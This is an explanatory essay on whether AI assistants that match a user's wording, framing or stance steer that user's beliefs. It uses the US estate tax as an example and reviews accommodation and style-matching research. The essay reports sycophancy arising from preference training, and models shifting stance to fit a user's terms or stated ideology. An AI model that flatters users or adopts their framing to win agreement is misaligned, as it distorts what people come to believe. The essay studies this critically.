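# When Matching a User's Linguistic Style Turns into Steering Their Beliefs

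## What an assistant changes when it adapts to a user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can give the same answer formally or casually, in British or American spelling, and in terms suited to a specialist or a child. Some of this variation follows the user's own style. People tend to speak more like each other as they talk, which communication accommodation theory was developed to explain, and language models do something similar. Style matching means making one's wording, grammar or tone more like the other speaker's, whether on purpose or not.

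People also tend to like those who talk as they do. An assistant that matches its users' style might therefore gain more trust than its arguments justify, and change what those users believe. This worry is plausible but may not be true, and it combines several kinds of adaptation that first need to be separated.

An assistant can adapt its register, vocabulary, framing and stance to a user. Register is the kind of language suited to a setting, such as formal, casual or technical. Vocabulary is the choice of names for the things under discussion. Framing is the choice of terms, values and comparisons used to present an issue, and stance is the position an answer takes on the question. Each relates differently to the substance of an answer, meaning its claims, evidence, stated confidence and recommendations, apart from their wording.

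### One question, asked four ways

The United States taxes large estates when their owners die, and the two main parties disagree about whether it should. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Estate and Gift Tax* (2025), the tax takes 40% of the value above an exemption of $15 million per person in 2026. In 2019 it applied to 2,129 estates, or 0.07% of deaths. Supporters note that nobody pays income tax on the rise in an asset's value during the dead owner's lifetime, so without an estate tax this gain might never be taxed. Opponents reply that the other assets in an estate have already been subject to income tax, and they object to taxing people at death.

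Suppose two people put the matter to an assistant. One writes, "Could you advise whether Congress ought to repeal the federal estate tax?" The other writes, "ok so should congress just scrap the estate tax or what". A reply in the formal user's register might read:

> The estate tax applies at 40 percent to the portion of an estate above $15 million, and about 0.07 percent of deaths in 2019 resulted in any tax. The answer depends on which of two considerations you give more weight. Supporters point out that it taxes investment gains on which no one has paid income tax. Opponents object that much of the remaining wealth has already been taxed.

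The casual user might get this:

> It depends what bugs you more. The tax is 40%, but only on whatever's over $15 million, and about 0.07% of deaths in 2019 led to any bill. Supporters like that it taxes investment gains nobody ever paid income tax on. Opponents say a lot of the rest already got taxed once.

Both replies give the same rate, threshold and share of deaths, present an argument on each side, and make no recommendation. Register can usually change without changing the content because it mostly marks the setting and the relation between the speakers, and most facts can be stated either formally or casually. But the "but only" in the casual reply has no counterpart in the formal one, and it hints that the tax is modest. Casual English also drops hedges easily. If "some data suggest" becomes a flat assertion when the register changes, that changes the stated confidence, which is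 part of the substance.

Two more users ask the same question in the words of the rival camps. The third asks whether Congress should get rid of the death tax, and the fourth asks whether it should get rid of the tax on inherited fortunes. *Thune Leads Effort to Permanently Repeal the Death Tax* (2025), a press release from Senator John Thune's office, uses the repeal camp's name for the tax, calls it "purely punitive" and emphasizes family farms. On the other side, a bill summary from Representative Gomez's office urges a tax on "the inherited wealth of multi-millionaires and billionaires".

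An assistant could copy those nouns and leave the rest of the formal reply unchanged: "The death tax [or the tax on inherited fortunes] applies at 40 percent to the portion of an estate above $15 million." The figures are the same with either name, but the implications differ. "Death tax" implies that dying brings the tax on, which is true of fewer than 1 in 1,000 deaths. "Inherited fortunes" directs attention to the luck of the heirs, although the law taxes the estate, not the heirs. Here the figures that follow the name can correct the impression it gives. But a speaker who says "baby" where another says "fetus" has taken a position on what abortion ends, and no statistic placed beside the word will cancel it.

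How much a name alone changes people's views is uncertain. In 2002 the National Election Studies, a US survey programme, randomly assigned respondents to a question about the "estate tax" or one about the "death tax". Good Authority's *Public Relations and the Death Tax* reports that 72% favoured repeal under the first name and 75% under the second. The three-point gap suggests that the phrase did not decide the whole debate. Researchers who polled more than a thousand Americans gave the label more weight, writing that it "significantly changes" how people see the tax, in a post on HuffPost's contributor platform that also argued against repeal.

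Framing goes further than naming. *A Theory of Framing and Opinion Formation in Competitive Elite Environments* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which politicians can present as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Frames are thought to work by bringing related considerations to the front of people's minds (Hopkins and Mummolo, 2017, *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*). The Tax Policy Center's *I was framed!* describes a University of Southern California study which found that people bring several attractive but often conflicting ideals to a tax question, and that the resulting preferences shift and are easy to manipulate.

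For the user who said "death tax", a reply that adopted the camp's frame as well as its noun might run:

> For a farming family, the question is whether the next generation can keep the land. An estate above $15 million owes 40 percent in tax on the excess, and the return is due within nine months of the death, when most of the wealth may be in fields and machinery.

And for the user who spoke of fortunes:

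The question is whether the growth of great wealth is ever taxed. When shares rise in value over their owner's lifetime, the heirs inherit them without paying income tax on the gain. By some estimates, such gains make up 44 percent of the value of estates large enough to file a return.

Neither reply recommends anything, and the Congressional Research Service overview supports the legal rules and figures in both. But the first leaves out that only about 89 farm estates were expected to owe the tax in 2023, and that farms and small firms can put off payment (apart from interest) for five years and spread the rest over ten. The second leaves out the complaint that the same money is taxed twice. The framing changes which facts each user gets, so the substance differs even though every sentence is true. Changing only the emphasis and order would have left the substance intact.

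Users can also frame a question so that it assumes a disputed claim. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions such as "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" An assistant that simply explains how has accepted that claim. It could examine the claim first and still keep the user's tone.

An assistant that changes its stance to match the user changes the substance of its answer, because "Yes, Congress should repeal the estate tax" and "No, Congress should keep it" are different recommendations. The one complication is advice that depends on the user's values. An assistant might tell anyone who asks that repeal suits a person who cares most about taxing money only once, and that keeping the tax suits a person who cares most about limiting concentrated wealth. Two users who state different priorities would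 then get different conclusions from the same answer. Saying "death tax" is much weaker evidence of a user's values than stating a priority, since many people use the phrase because they heard it on the news.

| Layer | What differs between the paired replies | What happens to the substance |
|---|---|---|
| Register | "gave rise to any liability" or "led to any bill at all" | Same claims and figures, as long as the hedges survive |
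| Vocabulary | "death tax" or "tax on inherited fortunes" | Same figures, with a different suggestion in each name |
| Framing | Keeping the farm, or gains that escape tax | True statements in both, but a different selection |
| Stance | "Repeal it" or "Keep it" | The recommendation reverses |

### How a model comes to adapt

A language model predicts which word or part of a word is likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Documents tend to keep to one style and one set of opinions, so a model predicts better if it continues both. For example, pages that say "death tax" mostly go on to argue for repealing the estate tax. A model that has learned this pattern may follow the term with the framing it implies, and then with support for repeal.

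The results in *Framing the Narrative* fit that account. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked ten models matched pairs of questions in which only the contested terms differed, for example "Russia's unprovoked invasion" in one and "Russia's special military operation" in the other. Swapping the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models whose weights are public and in 4.2% for the three closed commercial models. The researchers acknowledge that the paired terms differ somewhat in meaning, so a model may have been responding partly to a claim contained in the term. Their design also cannot show which part of training produced the effect.

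After pretraining, developers train the model further to behave as an assistant. It learns from sample replies, and then from ratings in which people or other models mark which of two replies is better. This training reduces mimicry of casual language. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed openly published models through each stage of training, using a ratio that equals 1 when the replies to two versions of a request differ as much as the requests do, and 0 when the replies do not differ. For casual wording, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 scored 0.413 after pretraining and 0.009 after training on preferences. Formal requests still drew somewhat more formal replies, with a ratio of 0.141 at the end. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found a similar effect of assistant training on borrowed words. Llama 3 models reused more of the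 other speaker's language than people did, but the versions trained as assistants reused less than those that were only pretrained.

On matters of stance, however, raters may prefer replies that agree with them, and a model trained on their choices then learns to agree. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human ratings made it worse. An assistant can therefore answer a slangy question in standard English and still shift towards the opinion behind it, so how closely a reply resembles the user's prose is a poor guide to whether its substance has changed.

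The last source of adaptation is text outside the user's current question. Developers give assistants standing instructions, and some products store a user's preferences or notes from earlier conversations. The model receives this text along with the question and bases its answer on all of it. *Framing the Narrative* simulated such stored information by placing a short biography before otherwise unchanged survey questions. Calling the user liberal instead of conservative moved the models' answers by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, always toward the stated ideology. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

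Earlier conversation can affect replies even when it contains no such label. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) took real conversations between people and chatbots and added to each a new question with a factual or objective answer. The replies of two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, varied with the earlier speaker's group. In some subject areas, more than half the questions got different answers for Black and White users. The conversations differed in topic as well as style, so the title's claim about the way people talk goes further than the design can support. Each reply was just a yes, a no or a salary figure, so it had no register to match, and a user who saw one could not have noticed the adaptation.

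### Steering and informing

*Framing the Narrative* and the work on training stages measured how a user's language changes the answer, but not how the answer then affects the user.

Belief steering means moving a user's beliefs in a given direction by means other than the reasons and evidence offered. The user may already favour that direction. Someone who goes from fairly sure to certain that the estate tax should be abolished because the reply sounded like a friend has been steered, just like someone who changes sides for the same reason. Informing people also changes their beliefs, sometimes substantially. In *Stories or Science?*, Sides (2016) ran two survey experiments on the estate tax and found that correct information about who might have to pay it raised support for it, chiefly among lower-income conservatives and Republicans. Those respondents changed their minds because of a fact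 they could check, and could have rejected if it were false. A change of opinion is therefore not in itself evidence of steering. Whether steering occurred depends on what caused the change, and whether the same facts in different words would have had the same effect.

Even that test needs care, because there are two ways a casual reply might persuade a user who writes casually. The evidence may persuade her because the wording finally lets her follow the argument, or she may be persuaded because the reply's author seems to be her sort of person. The two cases look alike from outside. They lie behind the two questions that matter about style matching, which are whether it changes beliefs when the substance stays the same and, if so, when that would be wrong.

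## Theories of accommodation and what they predict about belief

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied two motives for style matching, to be understood and to be liked. These correspond to the two ways a casual reply might persuade a casual writer. The psychologists mostly wanted to know why people match and how listeners judge a speaker who does. For matching to change a listener's opinion, at least one more step is needed, and the theories differ on what that step is and whether it leads towards agreement.

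### Communication accommodation theory

In 1973 the social psychologist Howard Giles argued that people adjust their speech to whoever they are talking to. *Language, Communication, and Intergroup Relations*, a book in his honour, acknowledges that anyone with a little self-awareness already knows this. But most researchers at the time treated such variation as noise in their data. Giles and his colleagues set out to explain it, and called their account speech accommodation theory. In 1987 they renamed it communication accommodation theory because it had grown to cover gesture and other behaviour.

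Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, distinguish three things a speaker can do. Convergence is moving towards the other person's way of communicating, divergence is moving away from it, and maintenance is keeping one's own style whatever the other person does. Style matching is convergence in language. Giles, Coupland and Coupland (1991), in *Communication, context, and consequence*, mention a travel agent whose pronunciation shifted with the class and education of her clients.

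They also describe an experiment on divergence with people in Wales who were learning Welsh and cared a good deal about being Welsh. A man with a very English accent asked them survey questions in a language laboratory, and at one point called Welsh a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners replied in broader Welsh accents, and some used Welsh words. One woman was silent for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone.

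Convergence is upward if it moves towards a more prestigious way of speaking, as when a job applicant picks up the interviewer's standard accent. It is downward if it moves towards a less valued one, as when an assistant answers slang with slang. Convergence is symmetric when both parties move. In one study of conversations between men and women, each sex shifted towards the other's usual style. Convergence is asymmetric when only one party moves. Americans talking to Japanese partners took up their frequent murmurs of "mm-hm", while the Japanese speakers kept to their own habits.

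A speaker can also converge only partly, or converge on one feature while diverging on another. Giles and colleagues report that French Canadian shoppers in 1970s Montreal sometimes addressed English-speaking shop assistants in fluent English to ask for a French-speaking one. The shoppers matched the assistants' language while declining their service, so even between people, matching style doesn't guarantee a friendly message.

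Speakers converge partly to seem similar and so be liked (an affective motive) and partly to be understood (a cognitive one). Divergence can have either kind of motive. The Welsh learners diverged to assert who they were, and a therapist may talk much less than a patient to get the patient to talk more.

In this theory, the listener's reaction depends on the motive the listener perceives, so it matters less whether a language model actually has motives of this kind. Gallois and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment by Simard, Taylor and Giles in which French Canadians judged an English Canadian who switched to French. They responded well if they thought he wanted to break down cultural barriers, and less well if they thought the situation had forced him to switch. A listener who thinks the speaker is making fun of her accent will dislike the same shift. Later versions of the theory added that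 listeners like convergence most when it seems to take effort and to be freely chosen.

An assistant matches a user's style without visible effort, and a user who thinks about it may attribute the matching to programming or to a company's wish to keep her as a customer. Both should count against the assistant, but many users may never think about the matching. In *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Giles and Gardikiotis (2025) distinguish adaptation that a system carries out covertly from settings that users choose themselves, and they expect people's reactions to depend on which one people think is happening. The theory therefore makes no single prediction about matching by machines.

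The theory also makes no predictions about belief. Its propositions about listeners concern how friendly, attractive and close to them the speaker seems, and the full model that Gallois and colleagues assemble ends with each person's evaluation of the other and readiness to talk again. The closest this older literature comes to persuasion is a 1988 study by Buller and Aune, in which a man asked people to volunteer their help. Both slow and fast talkers were more likely to agree if he spoke at their own rate. This effect need not carry over to beliefs, because a pleasant manner is a good reason to do someone a favour but a poor reason to change one's mind about a policy such as the estate tax.

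### Adjusting too far

Over-accommodation means adjusting further than the listener wants or needs. The best-known case is elderspeak, the way some younger adults talk to old people: short, simple sentences, slow speech with exaggerated pitch, endearments such as "sweetie", and "we" instead of "you". The speaker is adjusting to a stereotype of what old people can manage. Old people do not generally talk like this, so elderspeak does not bring the speaker closer to the listener's own style.

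Such mistakes are common because speakers adjust to how they believe the other person speaks. Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire found in 1982 that when two people of unequal status talked, the junior one sped up and used a more standard accent, while the senior one slowed down and used a less standard accent. Both thought they were converging, but by any outside measure they were moving apart.

In the early 1980s, Linnda Caporael and colleagues found that some nurses used baby talk with groups of care home residents regardless of the residents' abilities. Residents who could look after themselves found it demeaning and irritating, while others with much lower abilities liked it and found it nurturing. Whether an adjustment goes too far therefore depends on the person receiving it as well as the words.

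In elderspeak, shorter sentences seem to help older listeners, but slow speech and exaggerated pitch tend to lower their opinion of their own competence and of the speaker's. Residents with dementia are more likely to resist care when a nurse uses elderspeak, although nurses may also start using it with residents who are already resisting.

An assistant that assumed a user couldn't follow a detailed answer because she misspelled words would be making the same mistake as the nurses. She might trust the assistant less if she noticed. Otherwise, she would just get a less detailed answer, and the omissions would affect what she came to believe. That effect would come from a change in the answer's substance, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of liking.

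People may forgive too much adjustment more readily in machines than in nurses. In a 2023 experiment with social robots by Edwards and colleagues, people preferred robots that adjusted too much to robots that adjusted too little. Giles and Gardikiotis suggest that too much adjustment at least looks like an effort to help. The experiment compared only these two kinds of misjudgement, so it doesn't show how either compares with adjusting the right amount.

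### Matching without a wish to please

Accommodation theory starts from what speakers want, but the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod think most matching needs no such motive. *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004) sets out their interactive alignment model, in which matching results mainly from priming. Hearing a word or a construction activates it in the listener's mind and makes her more likely to use it next.

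In one of the experiments they rely on, two people took turns describing pictures to each other. One of them secretly worked for the researchers and read from a script, which might describe a cowboy offering "the banana to the robber" or "the robber the banana". The real participant tended to use the same construction to describe the next picture. Copying this word order has no obvious social benefit.

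The effect was considerably stronger when the two descriptions shared a verb. Pickering and Garrod conclude from results like this that alignment spreads between levels, so that sharing words makes people more likely to share grammar, and sharing both helps them to share a situation model, which is a person's mental picture of who and what is under discussion, where, when and why. In a game where two players in different rooms described their positions in a maze, some pairs came to use phrases like "right turn indicator" and pictured the maze as a collection of shapes, while others pictured it as a network of paths. Both members of a pair usually ended up with the same picture and rarely discussed which to use.

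Pickering and Garrod (2006), in *Alignment as the Basis for Successful Communication*, add that speakers repair misunderstandings as they arise, and work out what is in the other person's mind only as a last resort. Brennan and Metzing (2004), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, object that people process language flexibly and differently for different partners, and *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004) argues for processes that are less automatic but not fully deliberate. Pickering and Garrod, in *The interactive-alignment model*, reply to their critics by defending the small role they give to thinking about the other person's mind.

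Even if Pickering and Garrod are right, alignment need not change anyone's beliefs, because two people can share a situation model and understand each other without agreeing. Their own example is an argument about the Conservative and Labour parties in Britain. Both sides must know which parties the names refer to, and roughly what those parties stand for, before they can disagree about their merits. Pickering and Garrod also note that a player could lie about his position in the maze while using his partner's way of picturing it. People can therefore align their wording closely while flatly disagreeing, or even while one deceives the other.

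It is also hard to see how priming could lead a user to a new belief when the assistant repeats her own words, since she was already using them. Priming would have more effect if the assistant introduced a term. A user who wrote "estate tax" and read "death tax" throughout the reply might start to write "death tax" herself, and perhaps to think of the tax that way. But the assistant would then be changing her style rather than matching it.

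In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark gave a different explanation of shared names. They found that people in separate conversations chose the same term for an everyday object only about 10% of the time, while people in the same conversation soon settled on a common term. They proposed that the partners had made a conceptual pact, which *When conceptual pacts are broken* defines as a temporary, flexible agreement to view an object in a particular way. Partners often kept using an unusually detailed name even after they no longer needed the detail to tell objects apart.

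Simple priming should work in much the same way whoever is speaking, whereas a conceptual pact holds only between the people who made it. In the experiment reported in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, listeners were slower to find a familiar object when a partner who had shared a name for it with them switched to a new name. They were not slowed when a newcomer used that same new name.

Conceptual pacts are agreements about what to call a thing, so they matter more for vocabulary than for register. If a user says "death tax" and the assistant adopts the term, the two have in effect agreed to treat the tax as a tax on dying, at least while they talk. This agreement is more likely to preserve her existing view than to change it, and an assistant that later switched to "estate tax" might seem to be making a point. But people often use names for convenience without accepting what they imply,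 and the agreement may lapse when the conversation ends.

### From liking or ease to agreement

The familiar worry about style matching relies on similarity-attraction, a theory that early accommodation research borrowed from the psychologist Donn Byrne. It holds that the more similar someone seems to us, the more we like them. If a matched reply makes an assistant seem similar to the user, she may like it more, and liking it may lead her to believe it more.

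Giles and colleagues collect considerable support for the early part of this sequence. Listeners rate speakers whose speech rate, accent and pauses resemble their own as warmer, more cooperative and more socially attractive. But some of this association may run the other way. In studies by Welkowitz and Feldstein, pairs who believed they had similar attitudes and personalities matched each other's pauses more closely than pairs who believed they differed. Since friendly feeling can evidently produce matching, a correlation between the two in ordinary conversation is weak evidence of what matching does.

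Listeners can also fail to perceive similarity that measurements detect. Giles and Bourhis found in 1976 that Black West Indian immigrants in a British city had come to sound just like their white neighbours, and believed they were converging towards them. The white listeners instead heard them adopting a working-class accent that the listeners themselves were trying to lose. Gallois and colleagues prefer to explain convergence through group identity, because that theory can also explain divergence and similarity-attraction probably cannot. They also note that people tend to attribute outsiders' good behaviour to circumstances and their own group's to good intentions, so convergence by an outsider may earn less goodwill. An assistant is an outsider to every human group, and speakers of a minority dialect might see it as an impostor if it replied in their dialect.

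Even when matching a user's style makes her like the assistant, it may not change her beliefs. Most people have friends whose opinions about tax they would never adopt. Liking probably affects belief most when a user has few other grounds for judging an answer, and least when she can check the claim or already holds a firm view.

Style matching could affect belief through processing fluency, meaning how easily a person takes in a message, even if it doesn't increase liking. Gallois and colleagues note that convergence spares the listener some effort, and psychologists have found that people partly mistake ease for truth. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported in 1999 that people were somewhat likelier to judge a statement true when it appeared in a colour that stood out from the background, although the colour was no evidence of its truth. If familiar phrasing has the same effect, a matched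 reply would steer the user's beliefs by seeming somewhat more credible than its arguments justify.

Text that is easy to read can also persuade legitimately, by helping a user follow an argument that she then finds convincing. But understanding the argument better may also show her what is wrong with it. So if fluency works through comprehension, it should help strong arguments more reliably than weak ones, whereas if it works by making claims feel true, it should help both.

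Either way, the matched version has to be easier to read, and it may not be. Someone who types "or what" at the end of a question has probably read thousands of pages of standard English and very few in her own texting style. Replacing jargon with everyday words would make a reply easier for nearly everyone to read, but copying her abbreviations might make it harder, even for her.

### Credibility and expectation

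In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles and varied only the supposed source. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. More students moved towards the article's position when they thought the source was trustworthy, although they learned the facts equally well from both. Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared. The experiment showed that people's judgement of a source can change their opinions, at least temporarily, even when the content stays the same.

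Psychologists usually divide credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. An assistant that matches a casual user's chatty style may seem more honest to her but less expert. Gallois and colleagues observe that people who want to impress adopt features that listeners associate with competence, including a standard accent. An assistant that gives up the written equivalent to sound like its user could lose more in authority than it gains in warmth. This conflict doesn't arise with a formal user, because matching her style means writing much as an expert would.

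The loss is not certain even for casual users. Giles and colleagues cite research in which professional interviewers thought students more competent when the students matched their speech rate and speed of reply, and another study in which listeners reacted very favourably to speakers who used a less varied vocabulary to match a partner's. Much probably depends on the subject, since expertise matters more in advice about a drug interaction than about which film to watch. A user who already believes the assistant is knowledgeable may also not take a casual tone as a sign of ignorance.

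Expectancy violations theory gives a different reason why matching can fail. The communication researcher Judee Burgoon first developed it to explain how people react to someone who stands too close or too far away. People expect different behaviour depending on the partner and the setting. When a partner departs from those expectations, people notice, then consider what the departure means and whether they welcome it from that person. An unwelcome departure does more harm than the expected behaviour would have done, while a welcome one does more good. The theory therefore predicts a backlash only when users think the matching is out of place.

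Work on accommodation supports this emphasis on setting. In 1984 Ball and colleagues studied how people judge speakers in job interviews, where norms are strong, and found that the judgments depended on whether speakers kept to those norms, whether or not doing so involved convergence. For assistants, this suggests that slang that goes unnoticed in a reply about a film could grate in a reply about chest pain, even if the user wrote both questions in the same style.

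These predictions are likely to become outdated. Giles and Gardikiotis expect people's reactions to depend on whether they see machines as cold and competent or as warm and well-meaning, and they point out that these stereotypes change with the technology. A joke from an assistant might have startled a user a few years ago. People who now talk to chatty assistants every day may find a stiff reply stranger than a joke, in which case an assistant would violate their expectations by failing to match their style.

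The table gives each account's prediction for a reply that keeps its substance and changes only its style or terms to match the user's.

| Account | How matching might affect belief | Where the path could break | Predicted effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation theory | The user sees a friendly motive and trusts the reply | She suspects the motive or feels patronised | More or less, depending on the perceived motive |
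| Similarity-attraction | The assistant seems similar, so she likes it | She likes it but does not believe it | More |
| Interactive alignment | Shared words lead to a shared picture of the subject | People with the same picture can still disagree | Little or none |
| Conceptual pacts | An agreed name keeps a way of seeing the subject in place | She uses the name only for convenience | None from tone; shared names may entrench her view |
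| Processing fluency | The reply is easier to follow, or feels truer | Her own style is not the easiest to read | More, chiefly where the alternative is hard to read |
| Source credibility | The style affects how expert and honest the reply seems | She judges expertise on other grounds | Less for casual users if authority suffers; more for formal ones |
| Expectancy violation | An unexpected style makes her judge the assistant | She expects matching, or does not notice it | Less if unwelcome, more if welcome |

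## Evidence from human conversation

Testing these predictions requires measuring how alike two people sound. Researchers usually do this by counting function words, the short, common words such as "the", "of", "it" and "because" that hold a sentence together, because nouns and verbs depend too much on the subject. Ireland, Slatcher and colleagues (2011), in *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability*, give the example of two friends, one who works in an office and one who works in a rock quarry. They would describe their days with very different nouns, but probably with similar function words if they like and understand each other. People choose function words largely without thinking, and neither speakers nor trained observers notice when two people use them similarly.

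### Scoring a match

Researchers who studied mimicry used to code gestures by hand, and a minute of conversation could fill many feet of paper. Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker (2010) proposed an automatic measure for language, the language style matching (LSM) score. In the version for pairs, a program works out what percentage of each speaker's words falls into each of nine categories: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations and quantifiers such as "few". Each category then gets a score:

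LSM = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂ + 0.0001)

p₁ and p₂ are the two speakers' percentages, and the tiny number at the end prevents division by zero when neither speaker uses the category. The average of the nine scores is the pair's LSM score, which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose articles make up 6% of one person's words and 8% of the other's. The gap is 2 and the sum is 14, so the score is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. If personal pronouns make up 14% and 7%, the score is 1 − 7/21, or 0.67. A pair measured on these two categories alone would average 0.76. Because the gap is divided by the sum, the same gap lowers the score more in a rare category. Negations at 1% and 3% differ by two points, as the articles do, but score only 0.50.

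The score needs a lot of text to be reliable. The casual question "ok so should congress just scrap the estate tax or what" has one article in 11 words, or 9%. It scores 0.80 for articles against a reply with 6% articles, but would have scored 0 against the same reply if the user had left out "the". The question has no negations, and if the reply has none either, the formula gives a perfect 1 for that category. The speed daters in the study by Ireland and colleagues spoke about 430 words each, far more than a one-line question contains.

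A high language style matching (LSM) score also doesn't show that either speaker adjusted to the other. Two strangers who both write like lawyers would already match. Because the score pools everything each person said, it doesn't reflect the order in which they said it. Müller-Frommeyer, Frommeyer and Kauffeld (2018), in *Introducing rLSM*, made up a conversation in which function words fell from 60% to 30% to 10% of the words in one speaker's turns and rose from 10% to 30% to 60% in the other's. Both speakers averaged 33%, so their LSM score was the maximum of 1.00, but comparing each turn with the one before it gave 0.51.

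The gap was wider still in 77 real conversations between German students who had just met. The median score was 0.82 for whole conversations and 0.17 turn by turn. Müller-Frommeyer and colleagues regard the lower figure as more accurate, but short turns must also pull it down, since a three-word answer may have no room for an article. The two scores were almost unrelated across pairs, so a pair that looks well matched by one method may look badly matched by the other, which makes it harder to compare studies.

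Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, use a measure that comes closer to convergence. They ask whether a speaker uses a category more often when the previous turn did:

coordination = P(reply uses the category, given that the previous turn did) − P(reply uses the category)

Suppose a lawyer uses an article ("a", "an" or "the") in 60% of all her replies to a judge. If that rises to 68% when the judge has just used one, her coordination is 0.08. If it stays at 60%, her coordination is zero, however alike the two sound. The measure subtracts her usual rate and is calculated separately for each speaker, so it can show that she follows the judge even if the judge doesn't follow her.

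### Matching people who are hard to convince

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues applied this measure to about 50,000 exchanges between lawyers and justices in the US Supreme Court, and to more than 240,000 between Wikipedia editors. Lawyers matched justices more than justices matched lawyers. They also matched the justices who later voted against their side more than those who voted for it. Wikipedia editors discussing a candidate for administrator likewise matched people more when those people had voted the other way.

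The justices whose style lawyers matched most were the ones they failed to persuade. *Echoes of Power* suggests that this is because speakers depend most on the listeners they have yet to win over. If so, simply correlating matching with success would mislead, because those justices presumably opposed the lawyers from the start. Matching could have helped a little and still been correlated with failure.

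In the Wikipedia elections, however, winning candidates matched other editors more during the debate over their candidacy than losing ones did. Matching may just be a habit of people who get elected, since future administrators already matched more than ordinary editors before they stood for election. Once promoted, they matched less, and other editors matched them more.

Turn length complicates this evidence. Long turns are more likely to contain an article and tend to draw long replies, so articles will follow articles even if nobody is copying anybody. In *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) reanalyzed the court and Wikipedia conversations using a different measure of coordination and accounted for reply length. In the court data, coordination shrank by a factor of nearly five on articles and nearly seven on impersonal pronouns.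 When justices replied to lawyers, coordination on five of the eight categories fell almost to zero.

Some matching, such as on personal pronouns, remained after the correction, so people do seem to follow each other's style from turn to turn. But Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, found that the link between matching and power vanished or reversed once they controlled for features such as length. The contrast between friendly and hostile justices may also be due to such features.

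### Liking and attention

Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002) found that how much speakers matched each other's linguistic style was unrelated to how good the conversation was, whether the participants or outside judges rated it. They studied 130 students in one experiment and 32 in another, who talked in pairs in private internet chat rooms. They also analysed the Watergate tapes, in which President Nixon talked with three of his aides. Speakers matched each other over whole conversations and from turn to turn. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker concluded that matching reflects how engaged people are with each other, and people can be very engaged during an angry argument.

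Ireland and colleagues found a link between style matching and attraction. They transcribed 40 four-minute speed dates between students and checked which pairs both wanted to meet again. Among pairs with above-median matching, 6 of 18 did (33.3%), compared with 2 of the other 22 (9.1%). The difference is large, but the numbers of pairs are small.

The daters had also rated how much they seemed to have in common with each partner, and these ratings were unrelated to the LSM scores. If this kind of matching makes people like each other, it apparently doesn't do so by making them feel alike, as similarity-attraction would require. Ireland and colleagues call their data correlational and suspect that interest and matching increase each other.

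The same paper also reports on 86 student couples who handed over ten days of instant messages. Three months later, 76.7% of the better-matched couples were still together, compared with 53.5% of the others. To find out why, one of the paper's co-authors and researchers at other universities later pooled five samples totaling 383 couples. Matching had a correlation of only 0.05 with commitment to the relationship, which could easily be chance, and of 0.10 with satisfaction, which was of borderline statistical significance. The pooled analysis didn't test whether couples stayed together, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it leaves little support for the most obvious explanation, that better-matched couples are more committed and satisfied.

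None of these studies separates people who grew more alike as they talked from people who were already alike. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* tries to do this in two studies, which compare convergence during a conversation with how similar the partners already were and how typical each person's style was of people in general. Typical language might be easier to process, and so more likeable to any listener. After four-minute face-to-face conversations, both men and women were keener to contact partners with whom they had converged, but after eight-minute online chats, only the men were. The evidence is therefore weaker for online chats, which are more like conversations with an assistant.

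### Favours, deals and surrenders

Other studies measured what people do for someone who matches them. In *Mimicry for Money* (2003), van Baaren and colleagues had a waitress in a Dutch restaurant repeat some customers' orders word for word and acknowledge others without repeating them. Customers whose words she repeated left larger tips. Because the waitress followed instructions, the experiment avoids the problem that people match those they already like. However, repeating an order also reassures customers that the waitress got it right, so they may have tipped more for good service. The experiment also did not test whether repetition changed what customers believed.

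Researchers have also instructed people to copy their partner's words in negotiation experiments. Swaab and colleagues (2011) predicted that this would help most at the beginning of an online negotiation, when trust is forming. Negotiators who copied early did get better deals for themselves than those who copied late. A better deal means that the other party conceded more, but they may have done so out of goodwill, without changing their opinion of what the goods were worth.

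Muir and colleagues instructed pairs to copy each other's words in a similar exercise, to test whether rapport, trust or liking explained the benefit. Copying question words such as "what" and "how" was associated with better outcomes. A negotiator who asks more questions also learns more about what the other side wants, so even an instruction to copy someone's words can change the substance of a conversation.

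In *Linguistic Style Matching and Negotiation Outcome*, Taylor and Thomas studied nine hostage negotiations, using transcripts of recordings from US police departments. They correlated the police negotiators' use of 18 categories of words with the hostage takers'. Over whole conversations, the average correlation was 0.46 in the four negotiations that ended peacefully and 0.05 in the five that did not. From one turn to the next, the averages were almost the same, at 0.05 and 0.04.

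Nine incidents is a small sample, and the statistical test treats the 18 word categories as separate cases even though they all come from the same nine conversations. Several categories, such as words about causes and words for positive emotion, also reflect what people said as much as how they said it. A hostage taker who has started to consider surrender will probably talk about different things from one who hasn't, and so will sound more like the police.

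In the turn-by-turn analysis of the successful cases, the police tended to set the style and the hostage takers took it up, for example by talking about the present and using positive words. In the unsuccessful cases, the hostage takers led, and the two sides matched each other's negations. These conversations are therefore poor evidence that persuaders should copy the other person, since the negotiators who succeeded were more often the ones being copied.

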